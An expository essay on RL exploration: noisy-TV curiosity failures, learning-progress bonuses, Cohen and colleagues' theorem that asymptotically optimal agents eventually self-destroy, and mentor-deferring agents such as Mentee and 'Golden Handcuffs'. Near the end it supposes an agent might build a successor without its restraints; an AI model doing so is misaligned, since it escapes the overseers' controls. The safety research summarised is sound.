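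Agents that explore by seeking prediction errors have a well-known flaw, the noisy-TV problem. Suppose a drawbridge is open or closed at random with equal probability. The best forecast is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 on every visit. The error on a new, predictable street may start higher, but it falls to zero once the agent has learned the street. The agent therefore ends up at the drawbridge, even though it has nothing left to learn there.

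*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind, in which some cells of a grid produced random observations. The agent trained a model to predict what it would see. When the agent's bonus was the raw prediction error, the model's error got stuck between 5.5 and 5.9. An agent that moved at random reduced the error to about 2.3.

Random network distillation (RND), a popular alternative, trains a network to copy the output of a fixed random network. The trained network's errors are large for unfamiliar inputs and small for familiar ones. In the same experiment, RND failed in a similar way when its input included the random observations, because each one looked new.

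A better bonus rewards learning progress, the amount by which the prediction error has fallen. At the drawbridge the error stays at 0.25, so the bonus is zero. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a method based on this idea, citing evidence that people also monitor their progress when they explore. It still describes reliable exploration amid such noise as an open problem. Part of the difficulty is measuring progress, because a lucky prediction can look like an improvement. *Curiosity-Critic* found that an older method, which measured progress from single observations, also rewarded noisy cells and could do worse than random movement.

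Lack of progress doesn't prove that something is random. A neural network that has lost plasticity may make no progress on a perfectly regular street, and a bonus for progress would then lead the agent away from it.

Novelty and curiosity bonuses can help an agent find outcomes that aren't in its model, provided that it can reach them through actions it already has. If an agent can only choose from a list of ten roads, the bonuses can't add a tunnel to the list. An agent that controls the steering could reach the tunnel, but its sensors must also distinguish the tunnel from other routes. If the agent records only how long each street takes to drive, the tunnel entrance may look like any other side street and earn no bonus.

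### When a trial can't be undone

The main objection to exploring for unknown possibilities is that some of them are disasters. In every bandit calculation so far, an agent that makes a bad trial loses a limited amount of reward and can go back to its usual choice. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates an irreversible mistake with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Without further information, the agent can't find out which is which until it is too late.

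More patience doesn't make a trial more attractive if the trial could do permanent damage. Suppose the usual road earns 0.6, and the dispatcher hears of a tunnel that would permanently earn 0.9 with probability p and destroy the fleet with probability q. With a discount factor of 0.9, the possible gain is 3 deliveries and the possible loss is 6. With a discount factor of 0.99, they are 30 and 60. In both cases the trial is worthwhile only if p is more than twice q, ignoring the small loss of deliveries during the trial itself. A patient dispatcher has more reason to keep testing a road that may have improved, but only if the test can't do permanent damage.

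Cohen and colleagues turn this problem into a theorem about asymptotically optimal agents. The argument has three steps:

1. Take any plan that a program could carry out, such as driving off the end of a pier, and suppose that the agent has tried it n times. Another environment could match everything the agent has seen so far but give maximum rewards for ever after attempt n + 1.
2. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in that environment too. If it keeps having the opportunity to carry out the plan, it must therefore try again, whatever the value of n.
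3. Suppose the plan destroys the agent with a probability of at least 1% each time. The chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most 37%, and the chance of surviving 1,000 is at most 0.004%. It falls to zero as the attempts continue.

With probability 1, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it no longer has recurring opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues explain the second term by comparing an advanced agent to a person, who can do some harm to themselves even with a pen. Someone with no ability to harm themselves would have lost many ordinary abilities too. The term fits a chess program less well, since it never had any way to destroy itself.

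The theorem assumes that the real environment has no "heaven", meaning that no course of action can bring the agent's expected reward close to the maximum and keep it there. If there were a heaven, the agent could stop exploring once it got there. Cohen and colleagues say that Inq, Thompson sampling and the other known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without this assumption.

The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on the requirement that the agent succeed in every computable environment. These include environments in which the thousandth drive off a pier brings permanent bliss, a possibility few designers would want an agent to allow for. An agent that rules out such environments can stop testing such actions, but it is then no longer guaranteed to succeed in every computable environment. The theorem also concerns an unlimited future and gives no estimate of when the disaster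 would happen, so it doesn't show that an agent that explores modestly is likely to destroy itself within a million rounds.

In an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader suggested aiming for Bayesian optimality instead of asymptotic optimality, since AIXI, a Bayesian agent, isn't asymptotically optimal and may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. The reply was that a Bayesian agent's exploration depends entirely on its prior, and that almost any policy is optimal under some prior. A Bayesian agent may balance learning and safety better, but nothing ensures that it balances them correctly.

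The agent can also limit exploration to actions it can probably reverse, or to states similar to those it already knows. Cohen and colleagues list several such methods, as well as exploring in a simulator. All of them need some prior knowledge of the danger. The dispatcher needs to know something about the tunnel to tell whether a van can return from it, and a simulator contains only the hazards its designers thought of.

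### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, such as a human operator. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action it expects to bring the most reward. Its expected future reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability of handing over control falls to zero.

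Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with hidden rewards and traps, where an agent that fell into a trap received a reward of −30 in every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than either its mentor or the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. Because the mentor knew every trap, this was an easy test of safety. Mentee's guarantee covers only reward, and they acknowledge that it could still destroy itself by acting alone on a mistaken belief.

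Plaut and colleagues prove a stronger result about reward. Their agent asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar situations, and both its regret and its number of requests grow more slowly than T. They measure regret against a mentor who starts from the same state and follows their own path, so an agent that falls into a trap does not count as successful. The result holds even if there are infinitely many states and some mistakes are permanent.

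For this to work, what the agent has learned in one state must apply to similar states, and the agent must be able to measure similarity. The guarantee weakens quickly when states can differ along many dimensions. With n dimensions, regret over T rounds grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million rounds, this is about 32,000 with one dimension and 530,000 with ten, ignoring constants.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, give an agent a mentor and deliberately make it averse to novelty. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a large negative reward, −L. After a long period of good rewards, the agent therefore believes it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. If its expected reward falls to −1 or below, the mentor takes over until the agent is confident again. With L = 999, a 0.2% probability of being stuck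 at −L forever is enough for the mentor to take over.

Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them. A takeover starts at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts for a number of steps proportional to ln t. With a discount factor of 0.9, mentors control about 19% of steps around step 1,000,000 and about 3% around step 1,000,000,000. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as its best mentor in almost all steps.

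The safety result concerns events that a short program can recognise. When such an event happens for the first time, the agent can't rule out that it starts a permanent disaster, because no past observation contradicts this. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the program, so an event whose program is 20 bits longer requires an L about a million times larger.

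This agent avoids novelty as a threat, whereas an agent with a curiosity bonus seeks it out. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent can't tell good surprises from bad ones. If no mentor has ever used the tunnel, the agent won't be the first to try it, even if it is safe and much faster. The agent also depends on mentors who never cause a disaster themselves, and it might build a successor without the same restraints. Like AIXI, it can't be computed exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen haven't yet tested a practical version.

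A mentor can make missing actions easier to find. A driver who knows the city may mention the tunnel the first time the dispatcher asks, which in Halpern and colleagues' terms means a high discovery probability on the first attempt. But the agent then finds only actions the mentor already knows.

### The price of caution

A cautious agent gives up reward if the world turns out to be mostly safe. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) measures this in a bandit problem where the world is either safe or risky, and a risky world can produce a catastrophe. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each kind of world, while the infra-Bayesian agent prepares for the worse of the two without assigning them probabilities. The infra-Bayesian agent still uses ordinary probabilities for the arms' rewards within each kind of world.

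When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had substantially higher regret than the ordinary agents. That agent would be a sensible choice if a catastrophe mattered far more than the lost reward, or if nobody could estimate how common risky worlds were. But its model already included the existence of risky worlds and what they are like, so the result shows how it handles uncertainty about a known danger, not how it would handle a danger missing from its model.
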